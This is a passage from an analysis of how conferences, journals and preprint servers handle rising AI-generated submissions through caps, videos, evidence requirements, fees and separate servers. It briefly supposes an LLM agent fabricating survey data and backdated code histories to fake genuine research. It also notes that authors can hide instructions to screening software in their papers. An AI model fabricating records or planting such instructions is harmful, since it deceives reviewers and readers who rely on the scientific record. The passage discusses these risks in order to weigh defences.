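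The video is the most unusual requirement. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author presenting. The committee treats a paper without one as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This could save a reviewer hours on a paper its author plainly doesn't understand, but it could also lead to the rejection of a good paper by someone who is nervous on camera or speaks little English.

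A recorded talk is not a very strong test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an LLM wrote. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. If one committee member questioned an author of each paper for ten minutes, 1,665 papers would take about 280 hours, or just under three hours for each of the 99 members, though scheduling the calls might be more work than holding them.

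STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual total and slightly more than the committee's upper estimate. STOC posted the list before the video deadline of 16 November, so it includes any papers that authors later withdrew or sent no video for. Submissions rose despite the rules, but they might have risen further without them. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, and nobody will know whether the talks are better until after the conference.

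FOCS, another major theory conference, is considering changes too. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are asking researchers for proposals until 4 January 2027.

### A yearly limit that depends on past rejections

The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART, 2026) received 45 to 50 manuscripts a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. Its editors blame generative AI for most of the rise. On 1 July they began piloting a cap on submissions. From 2027, an author can submit up to three manuscripts a year, but has to stop after two desk rejections (rejections by an editor without outside review). In 2026 the limits are four manuscripts and three desk rejections, including papers submitted before July. As at STOC, a paper counts towards every author's limits.

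An author gets a third submission only if at least one of the first two goes out for review, whatever the reviewers then decide. If each paper has a 50% chance of desk rejection, the author has a 75% chance of getting a third submission (1 − 0.5²). If the chance of desk rejection is 90%, this falls to 19%. The journal can therefore restrict people who keep sending weak papers without deciding whether an AI wrote them, whereas arXiv's cap applies regardless of how good an author's papers are.

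Desk rejections are an imperfect measure of quality, because editors also turn away good papers that don't suit the journal. The rule also counts a joint paper's desk rejection against each co-author. If a doctoral student and a supervisor have two joint papers desk rejected, the student can't send JPART a third that year, even one written alone.

The announcement doesn't give the number of people who were submitting more than three papers a year, so it is hard to estimate how much work the cap will save. Some of the papers will go to other journals and need reviewing there, quite possibly by the same people. JPART will review the pilot in June 2027.

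### Giving priority to papers with evidence

Instead of arXiv's cap, Avasthi proposes sorting papers by whether they come with the records that real research leaves behind, such as data, code, version histories and, increasingly, logs of what AI tools did. Avasthi would let papers with such records through quickly and hold back those without any. Software would check whether the methods support the claims, whether the figures trace to the data and whether the statistics come out the same when recalculated.

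This could work well for some papers. Suppose a machine learning paper reports 84.1% accuracy on 5,000 test questions and is deposited with all the model's answers. A script can check in seconds whether 4,205 of them are correct, as the reported accuracy implies. If only 3,900 are, the moderator can ask about the discrepancy.

A paper in pure mathematics has no data to deposit. Its evidence is the proof, which arXiv's moderators don't check. The author could supply a version that proof-checking software can verify, and AI tools have made such versions much easier to write. But a correct proof can still interest nobody. The fast lane might even favour AI agents over people, since an agent can log every step as it works, while a mathematician who thinks at a blackboard may have only the final draft to show.

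Fabricated records are a different problem. An LLM agent could invent 200 survey responses that show the desired effect, write the analysis code, and save it in stages with false dates to suggest months of work. Anyone who reran the code would get the reported statistics, because the agent made up the data to fit them. Avasthi argues that convincing fakes are hard to produce at scale, which is probably still true of microscope images or telescope data, but much less so of surveys and simulations. Records that somebody else has dated, such as a study plan registered before the data came in, are better evidence, though a patient fraudster can register a plan too.

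An invented example shows how much both problems matter. Of 1,000 papers, 60 are poor. The software passes 95% of good papers and 30% of poor ones, and moderators read the rest.

| Situation | Papers held for moderators | Poor papers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every good paper has records to attach | 89 | 42 |
| A fifth of the good papers are pure theory and have none | 268 | 42 |
| Every good paper has records, but 90% of poor papers now pass with fabricated ones | 53 | 6 |

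In the second row, moderators have three times as many papers to read but don't find any more poor ones. In the third, their workload looks the lightest, but nearly nine in ten of the papers they read are good, and 54 of the 60 poor papers have gone through without a moderator reading them.

The real error rates would depend on the software and on how authors reacted to it. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) found problems with AI tools for peer review. Software has also done poorly on simpler tasks. The LaTeX detector described earlier missed more than half of the proofs by newer LLMs, and in the audit of computing education papers, people could confirm few of the references that software had flagged as suspicious. Judging whether a paper's methods support its claims is harder than either task, and authors can also hide instructions to the software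 in their text. It is therefore much safer for software to flag a mismatch for a moderator than to decide by itself.

The closest existing plan to Avasthi's proposal is for bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine. *Preprints as research record* (Stein, 2026) describes how their operator, openRxiv, wants to link each preprint to its data, code, protocols, reviews and provenance. The aim is to make research easier to reuse, and screening would still come first. Stein says incomplete records generally aren't the researchers' fault, because submission systems and standards have made complete ones hard to assemble. Until that changes, a fast lane for complete records would delay plenty of honest work.

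openRxiv also has more time than arXiv to try this. The two servers receive over 6,000 submissions a month between them, about a seventh of arXiv's total. In October 2026, openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reported more AI-assisted submissions but not yet the deluge that other servers were facing.

Storing the evidence also costs money. Many researchers keep data and protocols in OSF Projects, a service of the Center for Open Science, but since 16 November 2026 they haven't been able to create new projects there. All projects become read-only on 19 February 2027, though links to them will keep working, according to the center's *OSF Projects Transition*. The center's *Changes to OSF Projects* attributes the changes to scarcer grants and the cost of maintaining a complicated service, and lists AI-related downloading as a smaller expense.

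Requiring authors to disclose their use of AI takes much less work, but it achieves little if nobody acts on false statements. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three papers that reputable journals sent out for review within two months. Munger judged all three to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required a disclosure, and each paper's was missing or incomplete, but the editors declined to act. Munger identified the AI text by eye and could be wrong about some of it. Even so, an editor who won't ask about a missing disclosure seems unlikely to check a folder of raw data.

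### Separate servers for AI-generated papers

Some people would rather send AI-generated papers to separate venues. SocArXiv points authors to aiXiv, which accepts work produced by LLMs, and Cohen is happy for such papers to go there. A branch of viXra, an archive with very few entry checks, has accepted AI-assisted papers since March 2025. ai-archive.io publishes AI-generated papers with AI-generated reviews, and clawXiv and the *Journal of AI-generated Papers* also specialise in AI-generated work.

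Another way to limit submissions is to charge a fee. The company behind the viXra branch also runs rxiVerse, which charges $19 for each new article. Someone who posts twenty papers a month would pay $380, which might put off a hobbyist, but a paper mill could add the fee to its price. A fee would also burden honest authors without funding, who can post on arXiv for free.

Supporters want these servers to record which AI system produced a paper and how much a person guided or checked it. Readers could then search for AI-generated results or exclude them. Moderators elsewhere could also redirect a paper there instead of rejecting it.

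Servers for AI-generated papers don't seem to be drawing many papers away from arXiv, which received record numbers of submissions in September and October 2026, when most of these servers were already open. They have little to offer the authors who cause arXiv the most trouble. Someone padding a CV wants the paper to look like ordinary research, and posting it on one of these servers would identify it as AI-generated. An author who has carefully checked an AI's proof would also prefer arXiv, because its rules allow such papers and specialists are more likely to read them there. The authors most willing to move may be enthusiasts who are open about their use of AI and want to see what it can do.

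### Who bears the cost

The entries in this table are judgements based on the cases above, except for the row on arXiv's cap, which is there for comparison.

| Choice | Honest prolific authors | Newcomers | Moderators and reviewers | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject more papers | Longer waits | Closer scrutiny | Most of the cost | Some poor papers get through |
| Close a general server | Have to find another | May have nowhere to post | Work moves to other servers | More places to search |
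| Exclude some subjects | Lose a server if their subject is excluded | The same, with fewer contacts to ask for advice | Quick rejections, but disputes over borderline papers | Miss good work in those subjects |
| arXiv's cap | Delays, mainly for those who work alone | Rejections use up slots | Less work from heavy submitters | Some results appear later |
| STOC's limit and videos | Up to five videos to record | A poor talk can sink a good paper | Videos to watch, if they choose to | Little cost |
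| JPART's yearly limit | Take extra papers elsewhere | Two desk rejections end their year | Less work at JPART, more at other journals | Little cost |
| Fast lane for evidence | Theorists wait longer | Need somewhere to store records | Have to read papers without records | May trust fabricated records |
| Machine screening | More papers, so more false alarms | Unusual work may look suspicious | Have to check alarms and update tools | Poor papers that fool the software |
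| Separate servers | Smaller audience if they move | The same, and less recognition | Little relief unless authors move | More places to search |
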